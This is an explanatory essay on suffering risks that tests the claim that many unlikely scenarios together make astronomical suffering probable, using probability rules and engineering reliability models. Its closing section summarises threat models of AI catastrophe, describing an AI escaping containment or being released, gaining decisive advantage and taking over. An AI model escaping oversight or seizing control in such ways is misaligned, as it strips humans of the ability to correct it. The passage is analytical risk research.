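# Why astronomical suffering can be likelier than any single scenario that would cause it

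## The argument and where it comes from

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. People who study such risks usually have in mind a distant future in which an enormous number of beings could suffer, because civilisation has spread beyond Earth or has learned to build artificial minds that can suffer. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks.

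Any particular scenario that leads to astronomical suffering sounds far-fetched, and writers in the field grant that each one may be unlikely. They argue that the scenarios should be judged together. Astronomical suffering could come about in many ways, and one would be enough, so the chance that at least one happens may be fairly high even though the chance of each is small. Proponents have seldom spent more than a few sentences on this argument.

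### Two definitions

Max Daniel gave the better-known definition in a conference talk, published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). He defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering of cosmic extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Sotala and Gloor (2017) used almost the same words in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still uses a version of them.

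The current text of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gives the other definition. There, an s-risk is the risk of an event that would cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", and the yardstick for significance is expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the average amount of suffering across every way the future might go, with each weighted by its probability. Anthony DiGiovanni explains in the Center's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that this average covers only suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control.

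The Center moved to this relative definition because the absolute one includes too much. A galaxy of flourishing people who occasionally have headaches could contain more total suffering than Earth has ever seen, yet hardly anyone regards that future as a catastrophe to prevent. But under the relative definition, whether an event counts can depend on which other scenarios people have thought of. Suppose expected future suffering is 10 units and some event would add 8, enough to count as significant. If somebody then thinks of a new scenario with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing 100,000 units, the expectation rises by 1,000 and the first event no longer counts, although nothing about it has changed. This is a problem for an argument about the chance that at least one scenario occurs, because adding a scenario to the list can disqualify others already on it. "S-risk" is therefore used here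 in the absolute sense, which keeps the threshold fixed.

A future can therefore include an s-risk without being bad overall. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones. They count this as an s-risk, even though there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Sotala and Gloor use a separate term, "net suffering outcome", for a world in which more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than with happiness.

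### Scenarios, known and unknown

A scenario is one described way in which astronomical suffering could come about. These five recur in the literature:

- People carry wild animals to other planets, or seed life across the galaxy, and hunger, disease and predation go with them.
- Useful algorithms, running in enormous numbers, turn out to resemble the pain processes in animal brains so closely that they suffer.
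- A civilisation or an AI system runs detailed simulations of evolution or warfare, and the simulated creatures are sentient.
- A sadistic dictator gains lasting control of technology that allows cruelty on a far larger scale than any past tyrant could manage.
- In an escalating conflict, one side threatens to create vast suffering in order to make the other yield, and then does it.

The first three come from Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). Baumann, in *A typology of s-risks* (2018), would call them incidental, because the suffering is a by-product of some other aim. He calls the last two agential, because somebody causes the harm on purpose. His remaining category, natural s-risks, covers suffering that no powerful agent causes, for instance if animal life like Earth's were common on many planets. He finds these less worrying than the other two kinds.

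Baumann also divides s-risks into known ones, which people can already conceive of, and unknown ones, which nobody has thought of or which nobody today could comprehend, as a medieval scholar could not have comprehended the atomic bomb. Unknown s-risks can fall into any of his categories. An unforeseen mechanism might produce suffering as a by-product, future agents might acquire reasons to do harm that nobody has now, or a discovery might reveal that the universe already contains astronomical suffering.

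### Some vocabulary from probability

A disjunction is the event that at least one of several events occurs. For example, a commuter arrives late if she oversleeps, the train breaks down, or the road to the station floods. A disjunction is at least as probable as the most likely event in it. A conjunction is the event that all of several events occur. The commuter arrives on time only if she wakes up in time, the train runs, and the road stays dry. A conjunction is no more probable than the least likely event in it.

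Events are independent when learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the others. If the commuter oversleeps, her train is no more or less likely to break down. The breakdown and the flood are not independent, since one storm could cause both, and news of the flood should make her more worried about the train. Events are mutually exclusive when at most one of them can occur, such as rolling a two and rolling a five on a single throw of a die. Once the die shows a two, the probability of a five is zero, so exclusive events are strongly dependent, although they are easy to confuse with independent ones.

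### How the argument developed

The oldest part of the argument comes from an essay that Tomasik began in December 2011 and revised until 2019. After entries on wild animals, simulations and suffering algorithms, his list of scenarios includes one headed "Black swans", a common name for momentous events that nobody saw coming. "The range of scenarios that we can imagine is limited," he wrote, and many more may emerge. Later in the essay he finds it plausible that something totally unexpected will dominate future suffering, perhaps a discovery in physics, neuroscience or philosophy. This claim is about where most of the suffering will come from, and Tomasik does not combine the probabilities of his scenarios.

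Althaus and Gloor made this argument in 2016, in response to the objection that their scenarios were speculative, perhaps extremely so, and should therefore be discounted or ignored. They wrote that even if each specific scenario has a small probability, "the probability that at least one scenario will occur may be fairly high". They included scenarios "not yet mentioned or thought of", and added that people tend to underestimate the probability of disjunctions.

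Just before this they make a narrower claim, which they call a "disjunctive prediction": extremely powerful agents with alien values and no compassion might cause vast suffering in one way or another. Such an agent would need to find only one course of action that served its goals and involved suffering on that scale. As evidence, which they call weak, they point to natural selection, which is just as indifferent to suffering and produced vast misery among wild animals. The narrower disjunction differs from the broader one because all its branches require somebody to build a powerful agent without compassion first, so none of them can happen if nobody does.

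A year later Baumann (2017) gave the argument its slogan, "s-risks are disjunctive". He wrote that they can materialise "in any number of unrelated ways" and that unforeseen scenarios plausibly make up a significant fraction of them. "Unrelated" is stronger than anything in the 2016 article, and Baumann does not defend it. He concludes only that the probability of some s-risk may be "non-negligible", and he supports this not just with the disjunction but also by saying that the underlying assumptions are plausible and that factory farming is a precedent on a smaller scale. He goes further in the typology, which he updated in 2022, saying that all his examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, but he does not estimate that fraction.

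Sotala and Gloor approach the same idea by considering what a good future requires, using what they call the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. In many undertakings, from domesticating an animal to keeping the microbes in its body in balance, several factors must all go right, and one mismatch can cause failure. On this view, a good future depends on many things going right together. Sotala and Gloor combine this principle with competitive pressures that may push civilisation in more or less random directions, and conclude that unguided development could eventually produce massive suffering. They say their considerations suggest this but don't guarantee it.

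The most recent version of the argument is the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*. It describes catastrophic suffering as arising through "many independent pathways", and explains that the scenarios "do not all stand or fall together". For example, if digital minds proved impossible, that would not directly address industrialised animal exploitation or authoritarian control. The example supports the claim that ruling out one scenario can leave others possible, but scenarios like these can still share causes. Farming animals across many planets and running digital minds on the energy of many stars both become likelier if civilisation spreads through space, so evidence for one is some evidence for the other, and the two are not independent in the strict sense.

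### The premises

None of these authors sets the argument out in steps. Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. There are many scenarios in which astronomical suffering comes about.
2. Each of them, taken singly, is unlikely.
3. They do not all stand or fall together.
4. Scenarios that nobody has listed add to the total.
5. So the probability that at least one scenario occurs may be fairly high.

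The first premise requires a set of mechanisms that really differ, counted carefully. Existing lists of scenarios make it seem easy to support, but a list can grow without describing any additional danger. For example, splitting simulations into those run for science, war and entertainment turns one scenario into three without changing the total risk.

The second premise concedes a point to the sceptic, but it is not enough to support the conclusion. Calling a scenario unlikely puts an upper limit on its probability, while the argument also needs a lower limit. A thousand scenarios with a probability of one in a trillion each give a total of at most one in a billion, which is not fairly high. Proponents therefore have to show that the individual scenarios, though unlikely, are not absurdly so. Baumann points out that factory farming arose from economic incentives and technical capacity, without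 anyone wanting animals to suffer, and that the same combination could recur on a larger scale. Daniel argues that the scenarios require no technology beyond what people already expect for unrelated reasons, chiefly artificial sentience and superintelligent AI. These considerations make a probability of one in a trillion hard to defend for the better-supported scenarios, but they do not establish whether the right figure is one in fifty or one in fifty thousand.

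The relevant evidence for the third premise is which conditions the scenarios share and how likely those conditions are. Showing that one scenario could fail while another goes ahead is a start, but the published statements go little further. All the scenarios share at least one condition. DiGiovanni notes that no s-risk can occur unless the agents who hold most of the power in the long run lack sufficient motivation to prevent it. If those agents turned out to care enough, the dictator, the simulations and the spreading wildlife would all become much less likely.

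The fourth premise needs evidence that present lists of important future technologies are incomplete, and also evidence that the missing entries involve suffering on an astronomical scale. Its defenders tend to supply only the first. The atomic bomb shows that people in the past could not have listed the important technologies of the future, which is good evidence that present lists are incomplete too. But an unforeseen discovery might do great good, or make no difference to suffering at all. Tomasik describes most sources of immense power as able to create more happiness as well as more suffering, although he expects people to use them in ways that add to the suffering.

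### How strong a conclusion

People use this argument to support two conclusions. The weaker one is that the total probability of astronomical suffering is not negligible, so ignoring it would be a mistake. The stronger one is that the total probability is high.

Baumann and the Center for Reducing Suffering claim only the weak conclusion. That is enough to answer readers who suspect that concern about s-risks multiplies a minuscule probability by enormous stakes, as in Pascal's wager. Daniel claims that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, so the probability he implies depends on how likely one thinks such extinction is. Althaus and Gloor's position is harder to identify because they make three different claims. They call astronomical suffering "a likely outcome" in a section heading, write in their key sentence that the probability "may be fairly high", and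 a little later describe the risk as "significant" although difficult to assess. Their reasoning supports the second claim at most.

The weak conclusion may not need a disjunction, since a single scenario with a probability of one in a hundred would establish it. The appeal to many scenarios matters when each is improbable enough to dismiss but their combined probability is not. The strong conclusion requires much more, either a good number of scenarios with sizeable probabilities and few causes in common, or a large probability for scenarios outside the list. DiGiovanni, who favours work on s-risks, concedes that nobody has presented a case that they are highly probable. He also gives two general reasons for thinking them very improbable. There is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future towards goals other than suffering.

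Some of the disagreement comes from how bad an outcome must be to count as an s-risk. 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen so far. But it notes that people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction, and it guesses that these are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself. The headache-prone galaxy is an s-risk on Daniel's definition but falls far short of this stricter one, so the total probability of s-risks could be high on the first definition and tiny on the second.

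## The probability that at least one scenario occurs

Althaus and Gloor wrote that the chance of at least one scenario occurring "may be fairly high", but they gave no calculation. The simplest calculation uses the probability of each scenario and assumes that the scenarios are independent.

### The complement rule

It is easier to calculate the probability that no scenario occurs and subtract it from 1 than to add up the probabilities of every combination in which at least one occurs. If two independent scenarios each have a probability of 1%, the probability that neither occurs is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the probability that at least one occurs is 1.99%.

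1. Each scenario has a 99% chance of not occurring.
2. Because the scenarios are independent, the chance that neither occurs is the product, 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.
3. Either neither occurs or at least one does, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, or 1.99%.

Simply adding the two probabilities would give 2%. The missing 0.01% is the chance that both scenarios occur, which addition counts twice.

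The same steps work for any number of independent scenarios. If their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the complement rule. The product in it is the chance of escaping every scenario, and the Center for Reducing Suffering has the same idea in mind when it writes that to avoid an s-risk "we must win every way". Some results:

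| Number of scenarios | Probability of each | Sum of the probabilities | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63.2% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

If a hundred independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of occurring, there is a 63% chance that at least one occurs and a 37% chance that none does. Adding the individual chances gives 100% because the sum counts an outcome once for every scenario that occurs in it, and there is a 26% chance that two or more occur.

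The total probability is very sensitive to the individual probabilities. In a lecture at MIT, Demaine (2024) applied the rule to a machine of about 130 parts that the band OK Go built for a music video and had to film in a single uncut take. If each part fails 10% of the time, the chance of a perfect take is about one in a million. If each part fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 73%, and at 0.1% per part it is 12%. Knowing that the machine has 130 fairly reliable parts is therefore not enough to predict whether a take will probably succeed or almost certainly fail.

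### The sum of the probabilities

In the table, a hundred scenarios at 1% and a thousand at 0.1% give almost the same result. In both lists, the probabilities sum to 1. This sum, S, is also the expected number of scenarios that occur. Each scenario adds one to the count if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it adds its own probability. This holds whether or not the scenarios are independent.

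The chance that at least one scenario occurs is never greater than S, the expected number of scenarios that occur. This is called Boole's inequality, or the union bound. It holds because a future in which three scenarios occur, for example, counts three times towards S but only once towards the chance that at least one occurs. The two are equal only when the scenarios are mutually exclusive.

Boole's inequality needs no assumption about how the scenarios are related. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture course *Mathematics for Computer Science* (2010) gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a hundred possible causes of meltdown, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a meltdown is then at most one in 10,000. Similarly, a sceptic about s-risks who can defend an upper limit on the probability of each scenario on a list could add those limits to get an upper limit on the probability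 that at least one occurs.

Proponents need a lower limit, and for that the assumption of independence matters. For any probability p, 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, and for small p the two are nearly equal. Replace each factor in the complement rule by its exponential, and the product becomes e^(−S). So for independent scenarios

P(at least one) ≥ 1 − e^(−S)

Demaine calls this Murphy's law, after the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. The name fits when S is large. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecturer notes that if the expected number of independent meltdown causes that occur is ten, the chance that none occurs is less than one in 22,000. But the name overstates the result when S is small. With S = 0.01, the formula guarantees only a 0.995% chance that at least one scenario occurs.

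If the scenarios are independent and their probabilities sum to S, the probability that at least one occurs lies between 1 − e^(−S) and S. When S is 0.1, these limits are 9.5% and 10%, so adding the probabilities is accurate enough for most purposes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a guide to calculating how likely complex systems are to fail, recommends a more accurate method once the sum exceeds 0.1. When S is 1, the limits are 63% and 100%, and addition is no longer informative.

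The lower limit is also a good approximation to the total, provided that the scenarios are independent and each is individually improbable. A sum of 0.5 shows how much the second condition matters, since the formula gives 39.3% however the sum is made up:

- One scenario at 50% gives a true total of 50%.
- Two at 25% give 43.8%.
- Ten at 5% give 40.1%.
- A hundred at 0.5% give 39.4%.

The error is never more than half the sum of the squared probabilities, which is tiny when every scenario's probability is below a few percent. Independence is the harder condition to satisfy because scenarios for astronomical suffering share causes, so the figures here describe a simplified case. Many convenient formulas require independence, which makes it tempting to assume, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Conditional Probability* (2015) mentions several famous cases in which people got into trouble by assuming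 it falsely.

### How large a sum the argument needs

Rearranging the formula gives the sum needed for a given total, S = −ln(1 − total), where ln is the natural logarithm. The last three columns convert this sum into approximate numbers of independent scenarios.

| Total | Sum required | Scenarios at 1% | Scenarios at 0.1% | Scenarios at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
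| 10% | 0.105 | 11 | 105 | 1,054 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |

No published list of s-risk scenarios has close to 693 entries. If the five scenarios that recur in the literature were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.2% for the probability of at least one occurring to reach 1%. Each would need about 2.1% for that probability to reach 10%, and about 13% for it to reach 50%.

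The first of these figures is modest, and someone who thinks the scenarios are merely improbable could easily accept it. The last is hard to reconcile with the premise that each scenario is unlikely, since a one-in-eight chance of a lasting sadistic dictatorship with the power to cause astronomical suffering would be alarming by itself. So a short list of improbable scenarios can support the claim that the total probability is not negligible, but not that astronomical suffering is likely.

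The Center for Reducing Suffering writes that the combined chance of the scenarios is "significantly higher" than the chance of each one, but the increase has a limit. By Boole's inequality, the combined chance is at most the number of scenarios times the probability of the likeliest one. If the likeliest of five scenarios has a probability of one in a million, the combined chance is at most five times that, or one in 200,000. A fivefold increase is small next to the uncertainty about the individual probabilities, since informed people could disagree about a single scenario by a factor of a thousand.

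### Why a long list proves nothing by itself

Adding scenarios to the list does little to raise the probability that at least one occurs if the added scenarios have a small combined probability. Suppose the most likely scenario has a probability of 1%, and each one after it is half as likely as the one before. The sum approaches 2% but never exceeds it. The first ten scenarios add up to 1.998%, and the next million add less than 0.002%.

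The probabilities could fall more slowly. If they went 1%, then a half of 1%, a third of 1%, a quarter of 1% and so on, their sum would grow without limit as the list got longer, but very slowly. A hundred entries would sum to 5.2% and a thousand to only 7.5%. The sum depends heavily on how quickly the probabilities shrink from the obvious scenarios to the obscure ones, which can't be inferred from the length of the list.

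Engineers calculate the chance that a system fails by drawing a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures and other basic events that could bring the system down. According to NASA, in many past analyses less than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the probability of failure, and the contributions of different events often differed by orders of magnitude. The parts of OK Go's machine also varied widely. Demaine reports that the bowling balls near the end of the video were very reliable, while the dominoes at the start failed almost every time. A spacecraft is a poor model for the long-term future, and nobody has failure data for civilisations. But if the probabilities of s-risk scenarios are similarly uneven, the total depends mostly on a few scenarios, and estimating those better would be more useful than making the list longer.

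Splitting a scenario into variants can also lengthen a list without adding any new danger. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some civilisation runs simulations full of suffering creatures, and an author lists a variant for each of ten purposes. If exactly one purpose would apply and all ten are equally likely, each variant has a probability of 0.1%, and they still sum to 1%. The total rises only if the author gives each variant a new probability instead of dividing up the original 1%. At 0.5% each, the variants would sum to 5%. People do make this kind of mistake when they estimate the probability of a broad event from its parts.

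Variants that can occur together cause a subtler problem. A civilisation that runs simulations for science might well run them for entertainment too. In the extreme case, any civilisation that ran one of the ten kinds would run them all. It would then be correct to give each variant the full probability of 1%, and the sum would be 10%, but the chance that at least one occurs would still be 1%. The complement rule, which assumes independence, would give 9.6% and overstate the risk almost tenfold.

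A new scenario adds to the total exactly the probability that it occurs while none of the scenarios already listed does. Calculating this probability avoids both errors. A variant of a listed scenario adds nothing. An independent scenario adds its own probability multiplied by the probability that none of the listed scenarios occurs, so a new 1% scenario raises a total of 10% by 0.9 percentage points.

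Describing a scenario in more detail is different from splitting it, because added conditions make the scenario less likely. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, notes that real disasters mix the two forms, since one might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is. Most s-risk scenarios are themselves conjunctions, meaning that several things must all happen. The sadistic dictator has to gain power, keep it, obtain the technology and choose to use it for cruelty. If each of these four steps had a 30% chance given the ones before, the scenario would have a probability of 0.8%. A fifth condition at 30% would lower it to about 0.24%. The probabilities of many vivid, specific scenarios may therefore add up to very little.

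### Accumulation over time

The formula also applies to a single danger that recurs every year, with the years as the independent events. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of a house on land with a 1% chance of flooding each year. The house has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, because 1 − 0.99^30 is about 0.26.

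Even a small yearly risk becomes large if it lasts long enough. A constant risk of 0.01% a year adds up to 1% over a century, 9.5% over a thousand years and 63% over 10,000 years. After 100,000 years, the chance that the event has not happened is less than one in 20,000. People who think about s-risks often consider far longer periods, so it may seem that any risk above zero makes astronomical suffering almost certain eventually.

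That conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying constant, which is a strong assumption even for machines. NASA uses the same exponential formula for components, and explains that their failure rate is constant only if they do not wear out and testing has already removed those with early defects. No comparable conditions are known to hold for civilisations. The chance that somebody fills another planet with wild animals next year is practically zero, because nobody has the means. It could become much higher once the means exist, and fall again if laws or values change.

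When the risk varies, S is the sum of the yearly probabilities, and the result depends on whether the risk rises or falls. Suppose the risk starts at 0.01% a year and halves every century. The centuries then add 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on to S, so the overall probability stays below 2% even if civilisation lasts for ever. A civilisation that settled permanently on compassionate values would be in this situation or a better one. If the risk instead doubles every thousand years, the overall probability passes 50% after about 3,000 years, compared with about 6,900 years if the risk stays at 0.01% a year.

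Uncertainty about the rate lowers the long-run total as well. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.02% or zero. The average is still 0.01%, but the total over 10,000 years is 43% rather than 63%, and it can never exceed 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero. Each year that passes safely is also slight evidence that the true rate is zero, so the years are not independent for somebody who doesn't know the rate.

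Civilisation may also end before the risk has had time to build up. If the risk of extinction were a constant 0.1% a year, ten times the risk of astronomical suffering, extinction would come first in about ten cases out of eleven. Scenarios that only civilisation could cause would then have a total probability of at most about 9%, however many years the calculation covered.

For the same reason, a scenario's probability means little without a stated time period. A 1% chance this century and a 1% chance over the whole future are different claims, and adding them together makes no sense. If the listed probabilities cover the whole future, they already include the risk that accumulates over time, so applying the yearly formula to them would count that risk twice.

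## How dependence between scenarios changes the total

The complement rule works only for independent scenarios. When scenarios share causes, their separate probabilities give only a range for the chance that at least one occurs. The chance is at least that of the likeliest scenario, because that scenario alone would be enough. It is at most the sum of all the probabilities, or 1 if the sum is larger. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, and the upper one is Boole's inequality again. Each limit is exact under some form of dependence, so narrowing the range requires knowing something about how the scenarios are related.

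### Fifty scenarios at 1%

Suppose there are fifty scenarios, each with a probability of 1%. The total probability that at least one occurs could be anything from 1% to 50%. Out of 10,000 equally likely futures, each scenario occurs in 100, which makes 5,000 occurrences altogether. The more often scenarios occur in the same future, the lower the total.

| How the scenarios are related | Expected number | Chance of at least one | Average number that occur, if any do |
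|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 39.5% | 1.3 |
| All need a prerequisite with a 10% chance, and each then has a 10% chance independently | 0.5 | 9.9% | 5 |
| All occur together or not at all | 0.5 | 1% | 50 |

If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, the 5,000 occurrences fall in 5,000 different futures. If the scenarios always occur together, they share the same 100 futures. If none of them can occur unless a shared prerequisite is met, all the occurrences fall in the 1,000 futures that meet it. Each scenario has a 10% chance in those futures, so the chance that none of the fifty occurs is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Nearly all of those 1,000 futures therefore contain at least one scenario, and the other 9,000 contain none.

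The expected number of scenarios that occur is 0.5 in every row. It always equals the chance that at least one occurs, multiplied by the average number that occur if any do. If shared causes make the scenarios tend to occur together, that average rises, so the chance of at least one falls.

Wrongly assuming that scenarios are independent can make the total slightly too low or far too high. It can be too low when scenarios exclude each other, as some s-risk scenarios do. For example, a dictator with lasting control of all civilisation has no rivals left, which rules out a later conflict between great powers. But the true total is never more than about 1.6 times the independent figure. It comes closest to that limit when many small probabilities sum to 1 and the scenarios are mutually exclusive, which makes the total 100% instead of about 63%. Shared causes can make the true total a small fraction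 of the independent figure, so the 39.5% in the example could be almost forty times too high.

The effect of a shared prerequisite depends on how likely it is. If the prerequisite has probability q, each of n scenarios has an overall probability p, and the scenarios are independent once the prerequisite is met, then

P(at least one) = q × [1 − (1 − p/q)ⁿ]

If all fifty scenarios share a prerequisite that has a 90% chance of being met, the total is 38.5%, slightly below the figure for independent scenarios. The total falls to 31.8% if that chance is 50%, to 18.5% if it is 20%, and to 5.0% if it is 5%. The less likely the prerequisite, the more it lowers the total, which cannot exceed the prerequisite's own probability however many scenarios are listed.

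### Which prerequisites the scenarios share

Baumann (2017) calls the ways s-risks could arise "unrelated", but then lists three assumptions that underlie them. The first is that technological progress continues, so that settling space eventually becomes feasible. The second is that advanced technology makes it easier to create unprecedented amounts of suffering. The third is that those in power may not care enough about the suffering of less powerful beings.

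Baumann considers all three assumptions plausible. For the first, he cites a 19% estimate of the chance of extinction or civilisational collapse, which he thinks is too high. If progress has an 81% chance of continuing, that prerequisite alone would lower the total for the fifty scenarios only from 39.5% to 37.5%. The other two assumptions are harder to quantify. Baumann notes that people may become able to settle space but have little interest in doing so. He also notes that advanced technology makes everything easier, so suffering doesn't follow from it unless somebody also has a motive.

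All five scenarios that recur in the literature need technology well beyond today's. They also need powerful agents who cause the suffering or fail to prevent it, whether out of indifference or cruelty. They differ in whether they need space settlement or artificial sentience:

| Scenario | Space settlement | Artificial sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals on other planets | Needed | Not needed |
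| Suffering algorithms | Not needed | Needed |
| Simulations of evolution or warfare | Not needed | Needed |
| Sadistic dictator | One of the two | One of the two |
| Threat carried out in a conflict | One of the two | One of the two |

The dictator and conflict scenarios need either many more inhabited places or enormous numbers of artificial minds to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Animals have suffered on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and it would be hard to far exceed that total otherwise.

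Natural s-risks can occur without any of these conditions, because suffering among animals already living on distant planets does not depend on human technology or anyone's indifference. But if Baumann is right to worry less about natural s-risks, most of the probability is in scenarios that share prerequisites.

### Are the pathways independent?

The Center for Reducing Suffering's example of digital minds proving impossible shows that the scenarios do not all occur together or not at all, which rules out the last row of the fifty-scenario table. But the example is consistent with both independent scenarios and scenarios that share a prerequisite. With a shared prerequisite, the total would fall only from 9.95% to 9.94% if one of the fifty scenarios turned out to be impossible for a reason unrelated to that prerequisite.

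A better test of independence is whether learning that one scenario had come true would change the probability of the others. If the scenarios were independent, the others would stay at 1%. With the shared prerequisite, each of the others would rise to 10%, because the first could not have happened unless the prerequisite had been met. If people learned that wild animals were suffering on thousands of planets, they could infer that civilisation had spread through space and that nobody with the power to stop the suffering had cared enough to do so. They would then have good reason to worry more about simulations and dictators, so these scenarios are not independent.

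The Center's own essay names technology and population size as two especially worrying variables. Growth in either would make several kinds of scenario more likely at once.

A weaker claim, that the scenarios fall into groups with separate prerequisites, is easier to defend. A guide by the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions three large-scale capabilities that could greatly affect the welfare of many beings: extensive space travel, advances in AI, and institutions of unprecedented stability. Civilisation might acquire some of these without the others. If the fifty scenarios formed two groups of twenty-five, each with its own independent 10% prerequisite, the total would be 17.7% instead of 9.9%. With five groups of ten, it would be 28.6%. But the groups are not fully separate, since nearly all the scenarios require powerful agents who lack sufficient concern for suffering.

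One prerequisite could even account for most of the total. In the forum thread *Probability of s-risk*, a commenter argues that some s-risk is almost certain if a very large civilisation spreads through the galaxy without common government. The galaxy has at least ten billion star systems that people could settle. If just one colony surrounded its star with habitats and filled most of them with wildlife preserves, the habitats could have about ten billion times Earth's living area, with correspondingly more animals. Those animals would suffer more in a single year than all the animals in Earth's roughly one billion years of animal life.

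If this is right, the probability of an s-risk is nearly as high as the probability of such a civilisation, and no list of scenarios is needed. But the argument assumes that the colonies choose more or less independently. If each of ten billion colonies independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of building such preserves, the expected number that did so would be ten, and at least one almost certainly would. Colonies with a common origin might instead inherit the same laws or the same dislike of wildlife preserves. The commenter allows for one such case by exempting civilisations whose government reaches every colony.

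### Common causes

Engineers deal with a similar problem when they install backups. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and needs only one. If each pump fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. But the pumps could also fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure, if a flood disabled both or a technician made the same mistake in assembling each of them.

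The beta-factor model, the simplest model of common-cause failure, attributes a fraction β of each component's failure probability to causes that disable every component at once, and the rest to causes that affect one component alone. If two pumps each have a 1% chance of failing and β is 10%, each has a 0.1% chance of failing through a common cause and a 0.9% chance of failing by itself. The chance that both fail is then about 0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.108%, almost eleven times the 0.01% chance for independent pumps.

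Common causes make it more likely that cooling stops, because both pumps have to fail, but they lower the total for a list of s-risk scenarios, because any one scenario is enough to cause astronomical suffering. When one cause triggers many scenarios at once, much of their individual probability falls on the same futures. Fifty scenarios at 1% each give a total of 39.5% if they are independent. If β is the share of each scenario's probability that comes from a common cause, the total falls to 36.4% when β is 10%, 22.6% when it is 50%, and 5.7% when it is 90%.

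In this model, a common cause brings about all of the scenarios, whereas a shared prerequisite only makes them possible. If a regime indifferent to suffering gained permanent control of civilisation, that might come close to a common cause, since it could spread wildlife, run cruel simulations and use algorithms that suffer.

Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures, but no such records exist for civilisations. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a common cause affects every component in the group. Engineers therefore also use models with more parameters, in which one cause can disable only some of the components.

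### Uncertainty that the estimates share

Scenarios that share no causes can still be dependent for someone estimating their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster uses the same method for all fifty scenarios. She thinks there is a 90% chance that every scenario has a true probability of 0.1%, and a 10% chance that her method is flawed and every scenario has a true probability of 9.1%. Her average estimate for each scenario is 1%.

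She should calculate the total for each case separately and then average the results. The total is 4.9% if her method is sound and 99.2% if it is flawed. Weighted by 90% and 10%, these give 14.3%, whereas applying the complement rule to the average probabilities would give 39.5%. If one of the scenarios occurred, it would be strong evidence that her method was flawed, and she would have to raise her estimate for each of the others from 1% to about 8%.

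EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, calls this state-of-knowledge correlation, and the US nuclear regulator calls it epistemic correlation. It can arise when engineers estimate the failure rates of many similar components from the same data, because any error in the data then affects every estimate.

Estimates for s-risks probably share a lot of uncertainty. Whether a computer can suffer is a fact about the world, not a future event, but for anyone who doesn't know the answer, it works like a prerequisite of every scenario with digital minds. The estimates may also share errors because the field is so small that many of the available judgements come from people who read one another's work. These errors could make the estimates too high or too low.

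### Scenarios with several steps

When a scenario requires several steps to all happen, as the sadistic dictator scenario does, its probability is the product of the probabilities of those steps. A calculation that combines several such scenarios must count any step they share only once.

Suppose that civilisation has a 30% chance of spreading through space and that, if it does, there is a 40% chance that nobody with the power to prevent large-scale suffering tries to. The chance of both is 12%. Twenty paths branch off from this point, and once it is reached, each has a 10% chance of being completed, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is completed is therefore 12% × (1 − 0.9^20), or 10.5%. Each path has a 1.2% chance overall, but combining those figures as if the twenty paths were independent would give 21.5%, about twice the right answer.

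The same mixture of "and" and "or" comes up in arguments about AI catastrophe, which usually concern human extinction or loss of control rather than astronomical suffering. Some critics say these arguments rely on a chain of events that must all occur. For instance, an AI has to escape containment, then become powerful enough to take over the world, and do it fast enough that nobody notices in time. Sotala replied in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that each stage has several possible routes, any one of which could be enough.

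For example, an AI might gain the freedom to act by escaping, or its makers might release it. A company could do so to keep up with its competitors, and researchers could do so because they trusted the system or thought it wrong to confine it. Someone losing a war might release it out of desperation. Or the AI could stay confined while people followed its advice so routinely that it was effectively in control. Sotala (2016) also describes four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans, and points out that they are not mutually exclusive. An AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power could later find a way to become much more powerful.

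In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala builds complete scenarios by choosing one option for each of several questions, such as where the AI's capabilities come from, how it gets free and how many AIs there are. The options for each question are joined by "or", and the questions are joined by "and".

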